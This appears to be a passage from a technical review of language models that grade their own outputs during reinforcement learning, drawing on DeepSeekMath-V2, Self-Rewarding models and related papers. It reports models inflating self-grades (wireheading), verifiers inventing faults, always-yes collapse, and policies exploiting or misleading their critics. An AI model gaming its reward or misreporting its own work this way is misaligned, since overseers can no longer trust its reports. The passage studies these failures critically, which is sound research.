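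This reward has a loophole. Faced with a flawed proof, the verifier can give the right score, invent a fault to justify it, and still earn the full reward. So mathematicians also graded a set of the verifier's analyses, and the team used these grades to train a second critic, the meta-verifier. It checks whether the faults in an analysis exist and whether they justify the score. Its own score, $R_{\text{meta}}$, became a third factor in the verifier's reward:

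$$R_V = R_{\text{format}} \cdot R_{\text{score}} \cdot R_{\text{meta}}$$

The team trained the improved verifier on both sets of grades, so it could check proofs and analyses of proofs. On held-out proofs, the average quality of its analyses, as measured by the meta-verifier, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its proof scores stayed as accurate as before. The meta-verifier had also supplied the reward, so part of the increase may come from the verifier learning what the meta-verifier accepts.

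### Rewarding honest self-assessment

The team then trained a policy to write proofs, with the verifier's score as the reward. When they asked the policy to write a proof and analyse it in the same output, it tended to call the proof correct even when the verifier easily found faults. They therefore made self-assessment part of the task. The policy writes a proof $Y$ and an analysis $Z$ of that proof, ending with its own score $s'$. The verifier gives the proof a score $s$, which is also $R_Y$, and checks the analysis as a meta-verifier would. The reward is

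$$R = R_{\text{format}}(Y,Z)\,\big(0.76\,R_Y + 0.24\,R_Z\big), \qquad R_Z = R_{\text{score}}(s',s)\cdot R_{\text{meta}}(Z)$$

The table works this out for six cases, assuming the correct layout and an $R_{\text{meta}}$ of 1.

| Verifier's score for the proof | Policy's score for its own proof | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
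| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

A policy with a completely wrong proof earns 0.24 by scoring it 0 and nothing by scoring it 1. It earns considerably more by repairing the proof, so the best strategy is to look for faults and fix as many as possible before finishing. The prompt helps by including the grading rules and an instruction to assess the work against them.

Honesty here means agreement with the verifier. If the verifier misses a fatal error and gives the proof a 1, a policy that correctly gives it a 0 loses 0.24. The policy can therefore learn the verifier's mistakes as well as its standards.

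This reward also keeps training the model to judge. Unlike LLaVA-Critic-R1 during its policy training, DeepSeek's policy judged a proof in every output. This works much like replay, although the policy practised judging only on its own proofs.

### Using more verification to make new labels

As the policy improves, its errors become subtler and the verifier is more likely to miss them. The verifier then needs new training examples, which take mathematicians longer and longer to grade. Shao and colleagues automated this work by running the verifier many times on each proof:

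1. The verifier writes $n$ independent analyses of the proof.
2. For each analysis that reports a fault, the model writes $m$ checks of that analysis. The analysis counts as valid if most of the checks confirm it.
3. If at least $k$ valid analyses give the lowest score that any analysis gave, that score becomes the label. If no analysis survives the checks, the label is 1. In unclear cases, the team discards the proof or sends it to a mathematician.

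If a single analysis has a 10% chance of finding a particular error, there is a 97% chance that at least one of 32 independent analyses will find it. Running more analyses also produces more invented faults, so the second step is necessary. Training on the resulting labels teaches the next verifier to find in one attempt errors that the current one finds only over many attempts.

Repeating the check doesn't help with an error that the verifier never notices. A proof with such an error gets the label 1, and the next verifier learns to approve it. In the last two rounds of training, these automatic labels replaced human grading entirely, so nothing outside the system would have corrected a shared blind spot. Shao and colleagues report that the labels agreed well with expert judgement in quality checks, but they give no figures.

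### Which weights start each stage

Each round begins with the verifier. The policy starts as a copy of the verifier, so it begins with whatever the verifier has learned about judging. GRPO then changes only the policy's weights, while the verifier supplies scores and its own weights stay fixed during this step.

From the second round onwards, the new verifier starts from a checkpoint that combines the abilities to judge and to prove. The team made this checkpoint by rejection fine-tuning, in which a model produces many outputs, a filter removes the poor ones, and supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to imitate the rest. They describe this step in one sentence and don't report how many judging and proving examples they used or what the filter was.

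The policy and the verifier come from the same model, but they don't share weights while the policy is learning from the verifier's scores, so the policy can't raise its reward by making the verifier more lenient. The two roles are merged afterwards using filtered outputs, and then there is another period of critic training.

### The competition results

For the hardest problems, Shao and colleagues used only the final policy, both to write proofs and to check them. It began with 64 proofs of each problem and wrote 64 analyses of each proof. It then took the 64 proofs with the best average scores, paired each with eight of its analyses (preferably ones that reported faults), and wrote a revised proof for every pair, producing 512 new proofs per round. The search stopped when a proof passed all 64 of its checks, or after 16 rounds. Mathematicians graded the best proof of each problem.

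| Competition | Problems fully solved | Share of points |
|---|---|---|
| International Mathematical Olympiad 2025 | 5 of 6 | 83.3% |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6, with partial credit on another | 73.8% |
| Putnam 2024 (undergraduate) | 11 of 12, with minor errors in the other | 98.3% |

The first two results are at gold-medal level. On the Putnam, the model scored 118 out of 120, and the best human score was 90. Mathematicians graded the proofs, so these results don't depend on DeepSeek's verifier being right. But they depend heavily on the amount of computation and don't show how well the policy writes a proof at the first attempt. To test that, the team compared the policy with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 easier problems. The policy did better than both in all five branches of mathematics tested, but the grader was DeepSeek's own verifier, whose standards the policy had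 learned.

### Did its judgement survive?

Shao and colleagues don't report verification accuracy after policy training. The rise from 0.85 to 0.96 was measured in a verifier before it was trained as a policy, so the paper doesn't directly show that the model remained as good a judge.

There is some indirect evidence that the final policy could still judge proofs. Its own checks guided the search, and the proofs of all fully solved problems passed all 64 checks. When it failed to solve a problem, it usually identified real faults in its proof. In another test, it made 32 separate attempts at each of 31 problems shortlisted for the 2024 Olympiad. The attempts it scored highest were much better than the average attempt, although DeepSeek's verifier again graded them.

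A model could do all this after losing much of its accuracy as a judge. Suppose policy training had cut its chance of noticing a certain error from 60% to 20%. A reward benchmark would show a large drop. But if the model's 64 checks were independent, the chance of all of them missing the error would still be less than one in a million. The search makes up for a weak judge by running it many times, so success in the search is a poor test of whether the model has kept its accuracy as a judge. The team could have measured this by testing the final policy on the same held-out proofs they had used to test the verifier.

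### A verifier that stays frozen

*Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (Wu and Raghunathan, 2026) keeps the verifier separate from the policy throughout. The verifier gives a verdict on a solution and explains what is wrong with it, and the policy uses the explanation to revise the solution. Stored final answers are enough to train the verifier to give verdicts, but they don't show where the reasoning went wrong. Wu and Raghunathan observed that a model which can't find a mistake unaided can often find it when shown a correct solution.

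They used this difference to train the verifier without human grades. The same model plays teacher and student. The teacher's prompt includes a reference solution and the student's doesn't. The student writes its feedback on one of the policy's solutions, and training moves its probabilities towards those the teacher gives. This is called on-policy distillation, because the student learns on text it has written itself. The full loss is

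$$L = L_{\text{distillation}} + \lambda L_{\text{verdict}}$$

where the first term measures the divergence between student and teacher, and the second comes from reinforcement learning with a reward for correct verdicts. After training, the verifier works without reference solutions.

One test problem concerns the limit of a sequence that begins with the numbers 1 to 2,020, after which every term is the average of the previous 2,020. The policy took the plain average of the first 2,020 terms and answered 1,010. The right answer is 1,347, because the later of those terms are included in more of the averages and so count for more. The untrained verifier accepted the solution, but the trained one rejected it on the grounds that repeated averaging leads to a different limit.

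The trained verifier's explanations can still be poor. On a problem about a slow watch, it correctly rejected the answer, but it first called an elapsed time of 140 hours wrong and then calculated 140 hours itself. DeepSeek's meta-verifier was meant to prevent this fault. Wu and Raghunathan tried that method with GPT-5.2 as the meta-verifier and found little benefit. DeepSeek trained its meta-verifier on expert grades and used a far larger verifier, so this result is only weak evidence against the original method.

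Most of the experiments used Qwen3-8B in both roles. The "Hard" problems were mathematics questions that it solved in fewer than 20% of attempts, and the "Hardest" were ones it never solved in 32 attempts. After up to 20 rounds of feedback and revision, accuracy on the Hard problems was 20.6% with the untrained verifier and 27.4% with the trained one, an improvement of a third. The paper's claim that the method roughly doubles accuracy on hard mathematics can therefore only describe the Hardest group, where accuracy reached 5.5%. The gain on hard science questions was larger, from 11.4% with the untrained verifier to 42.4% with the trained one.

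### Training a policy with the verifier's feedback

In these comparisons the policy's weights didn't change. Wu and Raghunathan next took a policy that had stopped improving under ordinary reinforcement learning and trained it to use feedback from the verifier, which they kept frozen. The policy wrote a solution, revised it using the feedback, and earned a reward only if its final answer matched the stored one. The verifier's judgments were never used as the reward, so the policy gained nothing by writing wrong solutions that the verifier accepted.

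In another version, the policy wrote its own feedback and nobody used a reference solution. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

| Training of the policy | First attempt | After 20 rounds of revision |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning only | 23.7 | 30.4 |
| Then training with its own feedback | 29.8 | 39.4 |
| Then training with the frozen verifier's feedback | 31.2 | 43.3 |

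Training with feedback improved even the first attempt, which comes before any feedback. Additional ordinary training did not improve it. When the policy gave itself feedback, the gain was about 80% of that from a frozen verifier's feedback on the first attempt and 70% after revision.

Separate weights may not explain the remaining difference, because the frozen verifier had also learned from reference solutions and the policy had not. A fair comparison would teach one model to verify in the same way and then keep training it as a policy. Wu and Raghunathan don't report that run.

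After ordinary reinforcement learning, which included no judging, the policy was slightly more useful as its own verifier than the original Qwen3-8B. This is a small piece of evidence that its ability to judge didn't collapse. However, usefulness here means how often the revised answers were right, which depends on the policy's ability to use feedback as well as on the feedback.

Freezing the verifier keeps its standard constant, but a verifier that learned from the old policy's mistakes may be worse at catching new ones. Wu and Raghunathan trained the policy for only one cycle. DeepSeek's method addresses this problem by training the verifier further on the new proofs.

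### What separate weights cost

Keeping a separate, frozen verifier takes a moderate amount of extra memory. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters occupies 16 gigabytes. Training the policy takes several times that, because the computer also has to store gradients and the optimiser's running averages, which a frozen verifier doesn't need. The verifier can also be smaller than the policy. On the Hard problems, Wu and Raghunathan's 8-billion-parameter policy reached 26.4% with a trained 4-billion-parameter verifier and 27.4% with the larger verifier. A trained verifier with 1.7 billion parameters did about as well as the untrained one with 8 billion.

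Memory is a bigger problem for the largest models. A second copy of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, would take 3.2 terabytes at the same precision. Developers can reduce the problem by swapping models in and out of the processors' memory. *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025), on a trillion-parameter model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, describes doing this with two copies of the policy, one for training and one for producing outputs. The training copy moves to ordinary memory while the other produces outputs, and sending updated parameters to the second copy takes less than 30 seconds. Developers could swap a separate critic in and out in the same way, though this would add some time.

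Using the same weights for judge and author saves memory, but not the computation needed to write judgements. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a separate Qwen3-8B critic that wrote out its verdicts used 24.98 hours of computing during one training run. A probe, a small classifier that read the internal activations of the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3, used 2.33 hours. The policy trained with the probe scored 0.643 on a science test, against 0.594 for the policy trained with the critic. GPT-4o had labelled the probe's training data and then graded both policies, which may have helped the probe. Still, the reliable judge that needs the least computation may be a separate model that can't write answers.

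*Verify Less, Evolve More* (2026) describes training a 35-billion-parameter policy to propose machine-learning ideas, with a frozen critic of the same size as the only source of reward. The critic judged each idea 16 times and the majority decided. More votes made the reward more reliable but took more compute, so 16 was a compromise.

### What separation gains in stability

A frozen critic gives the policy a stationary objective, as *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) describes it, so a rise in reward can't come from more generous grading. If the critic and the policy share weights, training the policy can also change the grading, so the developer needs another test to rule out more generous grading.

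A training objective that stays fixed can still be the wrong one. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) compares policies trained with separate generative critics of 4 billion parameters. One critic had been trained to judge and reasoned before giving its verdict. The policy trained with it was the better one for a while, reaching 803 on a reference rating scale, but it fell to 501 by step 460. A policy trained with the same kind of critic before any training in judgement stood at 542 at that step. The first policy probably declined because it began to exploit errors in its critic's judgement. In a further experiment with checkpoints of one critic, the most accurate checkpoint was not the best source of reward.

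Keeping the critic separate therefore prevents the policy's updates from changing it, but the critic's mistakes can still affect the policy. The developer has to stop training the policy in time or update the critic, which makes it less stable. DeepSeek compromises by working in rounds, keeping the standard fixed within each round and revising it for the next.

### Laboratories whose models judge themselves

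Several laboratories have described general-purpose models that supply part of their own reward. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes an early case in which the model gave itself feedback on open-ended questions, using a vote over several judgements. On RewardBench, which tests models as judges, DeepSeek-V3 scored 87.0%, about the same as the best version of GPT-4o tested (86.7%), and a vote over six judgements raised its score to 89.6%. A model trained to answer can evidently be a good judge, but without a score from before that training, we can't tell whether it was a better judge then.

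Moonshot went further with Kimi K2 by updating the critic during reinforcement learning. It first taught the model to judge by supervised fine-tuning on preference data. For tasks such as creative writing, the K2 policy then wrote several responses, and the K2 critic compared them in pairs under written criteria. Some criteria expressed general values, some were meant to stop the policy from exploiting the critic, and human annotators wrote others for particular kinds of instruction.

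As the policy trained on problems with verifiable rewards, such as mathematics and programming, Moonshot's Kimi team also used the policy's outputs and their results to update this critic. The team says the updates were meant to make the critic more accurate on the latest policy. This addresses the main weakness of a frozen verifier, because the critic keeps training on the mistakes that the current policy makes. The team also mixed selected high-quality examples into the reinforcement learning to prevent forgetting, which is another form of replay.

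The method assumes that practice at judging mathematics and code also makes the critic better at judging essays. The report gives this as the reason for the design, but its account of the method doesn't include the critic's accuracy on either kind of task. The transfer is plausible for an essay's factual claims and logic, but less plausible for its tone or originality, which a test suite doesn't measure. The report also doesn't make clear whether its actor and critic were always the same weights or separate copies.

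*Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026), on Moonshot's multimodal successor, describes a larger role for fixed rules. Rules determine the rewards for reasoning and agent tasks with checkable results. They also do so for many visual tasks, based on the overlap between the predicted and correct regions of an image, the number of wrong characters in transcribed text, or the error in a count. Generative critics add grades for qualities such as helpfulness and visual appeal, using several alternative sets of criteria so that the policy can't adapt to just one. For some visual puzzles, the older Kimi K2 checked the answers, a clear case of a separate judge. The report doesn't specify whether the other critics shared weights with the policy.

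In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the network that writes the answers also grades them on tasks that are hard to verify, and reinforcement learning trains both abilities together. Rules or test programs still grade the tasks that are easy to check. For the rest, the developers use written criteria and a small number of human annotations instead of the large preference sets needed for a scalar critic. They call the resulting scores "highly robust" but report no judging accuracy to support this.

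DeepSeek-V4 also separates and merges models, though along different lines from DeepSeekMath-V2. The developers trained more than ten specialists for fields such as mathematics and programming, then taught a single student to match them by on-policy distillation. For specialists $\pi_{E_i}$ with weights $w_i$, the loss is

$$L(\theta) = \sum_i w_i\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{E_i}\big)$$

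where each term measures how far the student's token probabilities are from a specialist's, on text that the student wrote. This replaced the stage of mixed reinforcement learning in the previous model. The developers argue that it avoids the losses common when one trains a model on everything at once or averages the weights of several models. The same method could combine a frozen judge with a finished policy, but the report doesn't list judging among the specialists' fields.

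### Limiting what self-judgement can decide

A developer can also keep the model's verdicts from overruling a checkable result. In *AudioRSI* (2026), a copy of an audio model compares its own lines of reasoning in pairs. The total reward is

$$R_{\text{total}} = R_{\text{outcome}} + \alpha\, R_{\text{self-critique}}$$

where the outcome reward depends on the correct answer, and the self-critique reward is a line of reasoning's average result against the others in its group. If $\alpha$ is small enough, a bad judgement can't place a wrong answer above a right one. But when every answer in a group is wrong, the outcome rewards are equal and GRPO learns only from the model's own preferences. That matters because self-judgement alone is a fragile reward. *RLVP* (2026), for example, describes a critic that shared the policy's model and was useful for finding rule violations afterwards, but collapsed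 as a training reward.

*Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes a stricter limit on self-judging for programming agents. The model being trained compares two of its own attempts only if both programs pass all the tests, and it picks the one with the better debugging and editing. A wrong judgment can therefore reinforce clumsy debugging or editing, but not a program that fails the tests.

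This experiment also comes closest to measuring judgement continuously while one model does both jobs. Every ten training steps, the researchers took 200 of the policy's comparisons and had Kimi K2.5 judge the same pairs. Agreement, measured by macro F1 (an average over the possible verdicts that gives each equal weight), was generally between 0.6 and 0.7. It fell somewhat at later checkpoints, while the policy's programming continued to improve. The policy may have been becoming a worse judge, or the pairs may have been getting harder to judge because a better policy produces attempts that differ less in quality. Having every checkpoint judge the same set of old pairs would separate the two explanations.

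## What goes wrong when a model's own verdicts are its reward?

When a model's own verdicts are its reward, it can earn more by giving better answers or by judging its answers more softly.

Suppose a verifier approves 90% of good answers and 10% of bad ones, and half of the model's answers are good. If $g$ is the share of answers that are good, $t$ the share of good answers the verifier approves, and $f$ the share of bad answers it approves, the average reward is

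$$R = g\,t + (1-g)\,f$$

which here comes to 0.45 + 0.05, or 0.50. The table compares three ways of raising it.

| Change | Good answers | Good answers approved | Bad answers approved | Average reward | $t-f$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 90% | 10% | 0.50 | 0.8 |
| Better answers | 75% | 90% | 10% | 0.70 | 0.8 |
| Softer verdicts | 50% | 90% | 50% | 0.70 | 0.4 |
| Approval of everything | 50% | 100% | 100% | 1.00 | 0 |

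If the share of good answers rises to 75%, the reward rises to 0.70. It also rises to 0.70 if the answers don't improve but the model approves half of the bad ones, and it reaches its maximum if the model approves everything. A developer who tracks only the reward would see what looks like progress in all three cases.

The last column shows how much more often a good answer earns the reward than a bad one. According to *Checking the Checkers*, the learning signal is proportional to this difference, although GRPO's division by the standard deviation adds another factor. With softer verdicts, the model therefore gains less reward by writing better answers. Approving more of the bad answers still raises the reward as much as before, because that gain depends only on how many answers are bad.

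Training can still work with a weaker reward signal. *Checking the Checkers* cites an experiment in which researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions, which would cut the average difference in reward between correct and incorrect answers from 1 to 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% when all the rewards were correct. However, Qwen models can improve even with meaningless rewards, and Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when the researchers reversed the rewards for 30% of the questions. The error rate also stayed fixed in these experiments, whereas a model that judges itself can become more lenient as training continues.

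### How an update reaches the verdicts

Let $r_\theta(x,y)$ be the grade that a model with weights $\theta$ gives its own answer $y$ to question $x$. The expected reward depends on the weights through both the answers and the grades, so its gradient has two terms:

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[r_\theta(x,y)] = \mathbb{E}\big[r_\theta(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta\, r_\theta(x,y)\big]$$

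The first term makes highly graded answers more likely, and the second raises the grades of answers the model already writes. The second term is zero when the critic is frozen.

GRPO ordinarily computes only the first term, even when the model grades itself, because it treats each grade as a fixed number. It also subtracts the group's average, so raising every grade in a group by the same amount changes no advantage. If verdicts softened in this uniform way, the average reward in the training log would rise without favoring any answer. The verdicts could still soften as a side effect of training the model to produce answers.

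The second term applies when the developer also rewards the text of the verdict. Suppose the model judges one bad answer eight times and approves it twice. If an approval earns 1 and a rejection earns 0, GRPO makes the two wrong approvals more likely and the six correct rejections less likely.

*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2025) tested this direct route. Wireheading means tampering with the measurement of the reward instead of doing the task. Africa and Ting had Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B write an answer and then grade it between 0 and 1, and they trained both the answering and the grading for 500 rounds. In one version the grade was the reward, while in another the models still graded themselves but the reward came from an external measure of the answer.

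The effect was largest on one-sentence summaries of news articles, where grades exceeded external scores by about 0.92, compared with about 0.20 on judging whether film reviews were positive. When Llama's own grade for its summaries was the reward, the reward rose to about 0.95 while the external score was about 0.05. A Llama model trained on the external score reached an external score of about 0.20. Mistral also inflated its grades in single-digit arithmetic but still answered 75% of the problems correctly, so a model can learn the task and inflate its grades at the same time.

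Even when training ignored the model's grades, they exceeded the external scores on summaries by about 0.55, so the reward did not cause all of the inflation. The external score was ROUGE, which measures word overlap with a reference summary, so a good summary in different words can score low. A grade well above the ROUGE score is therefore weak evidence of overconfidence. The difference between the two versions is more informative because they used the same prompts and only the source of the reward changed.

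There is also evidence that a self-generated reward can rise without the answers improving, even when the model writes no verdicts. Some methods sample several answers to a problem and reward those that match the most common one. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) explains that this reward favours the answers the model already gives most often, so training narrows its output to them. In *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, Ding (2026) describes how the reward then approaches 1 while accuracy falls, often until the model gives the same answer to every problem.

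This collapse appears only when training covers many problems, and Ding attributes it to the weights that the problems share. Through these weights, a small shift towards one answer on some problems affects the others, whose majorities then reinforce it. In a simplified mathematical model, the number of problems needed for collapse grows roughly with the inverse square of the strength of the link between problems, so a link half as strong requires about four times as many problems. In a small trained network, removing the shared component prevented the collapse, and restoring it brought the collapse back. In the simulations, models that began with confident answers did not collapse.

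### Always-yes collapse

Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026), in *Soft-SVeRL*, studied self-judgement on a task where fixed rules could show whether the answers had really improved. At Cohere, they trained the company's 7-billion-parameter model, Command R7B, to follow instructions with explicit requirements, such as a word limit or a banned word. The 56,339 training prompts had the same 25 types of requirement as IFEval. In most runs the reward came from a language model, but rules checked the answers in the evaluation.

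Before training, DeepSeek-R1 turned each prompt into a checklist of yes-or-no questions, usually between five and eight. A prompt might ask for exactly three bullet points about Paris without the word "travel". The verifier judges each requirement separately, and the basic reward is the share that it approves:

$$R = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} v_k$$

where $K$ is the number of items and $v_k$ is 1 for a yes and 0 for a no. An answer that meets the first two requirements but uses the banned word earns 2/3, so the policy gets some credit for partial success.

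Averaging over a checklist reduces the noise in the reward. If the errors on different items are independent, the variance due to the verifier is at most $1/(4K)$ for $K$ items, or 0.036 for seven, compared with a maximum of 0.25 for a single verdict. But averaging can't remove a bias that affects every item, so a longer checklist won't correct for a verifier that has become too lenient on all of them.

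The table shows IFEval scores after training with different graders. The runs stopped at different steps, which limits some of the comparisons.

| Grader during training | Steps | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 0 | 73.9 |
| The model's current weights, no safeguards | 400 | 55.1 |
| The model's current weights, all safeguards | 100 | 77.0 |
| Frozen copy of the initial model | 200 | 73.8 |
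| GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model | 200 | 82.4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, its larger version | 200 | 84.0 |
| Fixed rules | 200 | 87.2 |

Training on its own verdicts without safeguards lowered the model's score by almost 19 points. Dash and colleagues attribute the drop to always-yes collapse, in which the verifier comes to approve every answer. Once that happens, all the answers in a group earn the same reward, which gives GRPO no training signal. The answers would then stop getting worse as well as better, so most of the drop must have happened before the verifier was approving everything.

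The most useful comparison is the frozen copy, which was too poor a judge to improve the policy, though training on its verdicts for 200 steps did no harm. Poor initial judgement alone is therefore unlikely to explain the fall to 55.1%, and the judge's changing weights probably played a large part. A frozen run of 400 steps would give stronger evidence.

It is less certain that softer verdicts caused the whole loss. Dash and colleagues call the fall "consistent with" always-yes collapse, but don't report what share of items the verifier approved. Its verdicts may have softened, or the answers may have shifted towards ones it overrated from the start. As with the programming agents, having every checkpoint judge the same old answers would distinguish between these explanations.

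The paper doesn't fully specify how the training update affected the verdicts in this run. It describes the two roles as "optimized jointly using the verifier's own reward signal", which suggests that approvals earned rewards directly, but it gives no algorithm. Dash and colleagues argue that the shared objective doesn't favor better answers over softer grading. That is true of the full gradient, but if the run used GRPO only on the answers, the verdicts could have changed only as a side effect of training the answers.

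### What the safeguards do

The algorithm for the protected method, Soft-SVeRL, is explicit. It trains the answers on the checklist reward and trains the text of the verdicts through two further terms:

$$J = J_{\text{answers}} + \lambda_v\,J_{\text{labels}} - \lambda_p\,J_{\text{yes}}$$

The weights $\lambda_v$ and $\lambda_p$ control the strength of each safeguard. $J_{\text{labels}}$ is ordinary critic training on labelled items. Some of the labels are known in advance, and these give the verifier a standard that doesn't depend on what the current policy tends to write.

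Other labels come from replay, meaning the policy's own recent answers, including its failures. The model judges each item several times. If at least 75% of the verdicts are yes, the item is labeled "yes", and if at most 37.5% are, it is labeled "no". Items in between stay unlabeled. With three verdicts, a "yes" label requires all three to be approvals, and a "no" label requires at least two rejections. With eight, a "yes" label requires at least six approvals, and a "no" label requires at least five rejections.

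Replay trains the verifier on the kind of answer it has to grade, but the labels are the model's own verdicts. If the model is confidently wrong about an item, replay rewards it for repeating the mistake. Correcting such errors depends on the labels known in advance, much as DeepSeekMath-V2 depended on its human grades.

$J_{\text{yes}}$ penalises approvals. In answers that failed at least one checklist item, it applies to every item that received at least one yes, so it can also penalise correct verdicts. If an answer about Paris has the required three bullet points but contains the forbidden word "travel", the verifier should approve the first item, but the penalty makes that approval less likely. Dash and colleagues accept some bias here, but exclude fully approved answers to avoid suppressing genuine successes.

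Because of that exception, the penalty has no effect if the verifier approves every item on every answer, since no answer then counts as a failure. Replay would also produce only yes labels. The penalty can resist a drift towards approval, but once the verifier approves everything, only the labels known in advance can reverse this.

Dash and colleagues added or adjusted the safeguards in stages, training each version for 100 steps. They didn't test the full method with each part removed in turn.

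| Version | IFEval |
|---|---|
| Before training | 73.89 |
| Known labels, three verdicts per item, strong penalty ($\lambda_p = 0.5$) | 74.77 |
| Weaker penalty ($\lambda_p = 0.1$) | 75.56 |
| Replay added | 76.27 |
| Eight verdicts per item instead of three | 77.02 |

Each step raised the score by less than one point. IFEval has 541 prompts, so a score near 75% from a single pass has a standard error of almost 2 points. The total gain of 3.1 points is encouraging, but the individual gains are too small to show which safeguard matters most. The table also doesn't include a version without the penalty, so the penalty may be unnecessary once the verifier trains on labels.

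Some of the gain may also come from critic training itself, which can improve a model's answers without any reward for answering. A run with only the known labels would show how much. The biggest gap in the evidence is that the protected runs stopped at step 100, while the unprotected run had fallen to 55.1% by step 400. The protected runs therefore show that self-judgement can help for a while, but not that the safeguards prevent a later collapse.

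### An earlier method that judged in rounds

Training did not collapse in the best-known early example of self-judgement, perhaps because of how the verdicts were used. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of judging. The model then wrote four answers to each new prompt and gave each answer three scores out of 5. The best and worst answers became a training pair for direct preference optimisation. The resulting model repeated the process once.

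The model's weights stayed fixed while it graded a set of answers, and the training pairs contained only answers, so no update rewarded a verdict. The training wouldn't have rewarded more generous grading, because adding a point to every grade leaves the best and worst answers the same. If every answer had received a 5, Yuan and colleagues would have discarded the pairs as ties, leaving no data to train on.

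They measured judgement on answers that people had ranked. The table also shows how often GPT-4 preferred the model's answers to GPT-4 Turbo's.

| Measure | Trained on answers only | Judging examples added | One round of self-reward | Two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in the same order as the human ranking | 65.1% | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| Complete rankings correct | 10.1% | 13.1% | 14.3% | 14.3% |
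| Answers graded 5 that people ranked highest | 39.6% | 41.5% | 44.3% | 43.2% |
| Preferred to GPT-4 Turbo | – | 9.9% | 15.4% | 20.4% |

The model judged better after self-reward, although that stage added no judging examples. Of the 16.6 points it gained in ranking pairs of answers, 13.6 came from the earlier judging examples, which relied on human rankings, and 3.0 came from the two rounds of self-reward. The later gain could be partly chance, because the test had 541 answers to about 190 questions. The share of complete rankings it got right rose from 13.1% to 14.3%, a difference of about two questions.

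Most of these measures also can't detect softer grading, because they depend only on the order of the grades. The share of top grades that went to the best answer comes closest to detecting it, because giving too many 5s would lower that share. It fell from 44.3% to 43.2% in the last round, a drop too small to mean much. The test answers also didn't come from the model being tested, so the results are weak evidence about self-preference, a model's tendency to favour its own answers.

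Meanwhile the model's answers more than doubled in length. Yuan and colleagues noted that length correlates with estimated quality, and left open whether their method could lead the model to exploit errors in its own grading. Human raters preferred the later models in a comparison on 50 instructions, but those raters were the researchers themselves.

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) addressed two weaknesses of this method, which stopped training the judge after the first stage and favoured long answers. The model now also compared pairs of its own judgements, and the ones it preferred became training data for judging. To limit length, the new method used the shortest highly graded answer as the good example and the longest poorly graded answer as the bad one. Four rounds raised Llama-3-8B's length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 Turbo from 22.9% to 39.4%. The older method reached 35.5%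 with the same length control, so training the judge added about 4 points. The extra level of judgement had its own biases, including a preference for longer judgements and a drift towards high scores.

A model can get worse with further rounds of training on its own verdicts. In *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024), a Llama-3-8B model that judged its own answers had a length-adjusted win rate of 21.8% after two rounds and 16.9% after three. The paper's own method also did worse in the third round. That method used the same prompts in every round, and the paper suggests new prompts might have reduced the decline.

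### Separate critics and reward hacking

Even with a separate critic, a policy can raise its reward by exploiting the critic's errors, which researchers call reward hacking. A frozen critic can also approve more wrong answers over time, because the answers it judges change. *Checking the Checkers* describes a verifier that approved 32% of wrong answers from weaker models but 83% of those from stronger ones.

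Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied reward hacking systematically in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. (This Liu is not the first author of *SPARK*.) They had a reference judge, GPT-OSS-120B, score answers to general requests from 0 to 9, and trained smaller Qwen3 critics to reproduce its scores. Each critic then supplied the reward for training policies based on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B. During this training, the reference judge scored the policies' answers to new requests.

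Critics that scored answers without first reasoning about them led to severe reward hacking at every size from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Most policies eventually earned the maximum score of 9 from their own critic, while the reference judge's scores rose at first and then fell. Larger critics delayed the fall and allowed a higher peak. A penalty for diverging from the original policy didn't prevent the fall, and neither did giving the 14-billion-parameter critic written criteria for each request.

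Some critics that reasoned first did better by the reference judge's standard. For several critics, the table shows agreement with that judge on a fixed test set (100 is perfect agreement) and the outcome of training policies on each critic.

| Critic | Agreement with the reference judge | Reference scores of its policies at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Low |
| 14B, no reasoning, written criteria | 89.7 | Low |
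| 4B, reasoning, reinforcement learning only | 85.1 | Low |
| 8B, reasoning, reinforcement learning only | 86.0 | Low |
| 4B, reasoning, imitated the reference judge first | 85.9 | High |
| 8B, reasoning, imitated the reference judge first | 89.3 | High |

Agreement on the test set predicted these outcomes poorly. Policies trained with the critic that had the highest agreement in the table ended with low scores, while policies trained with a critic that agreed almost 4 points less ended with high scores. Two of the 4-billion-parameter reasoning critics differed by less than one point of agreement, yet one led to low scores and the other to high scores. But the high scores don't show that the answers were good, because Liu and colleagues found that policies can learn to write answers that mislead both their own critic and other critics.

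### When a more accurate critic is a worse reward

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* reports a similar mismatch in creative writing. The researchers trained a 32-billion-parameter reference judge on pairs of Reddit stories labeled by readers' votes, and it agreed with the votes on 79% of new pairs. They then used its verdicts to train smaller critics, some by imitation to give only a verdict and others by reinforcement learning to reason first. The reasoning critics agreed with the reference judge more often at every size.

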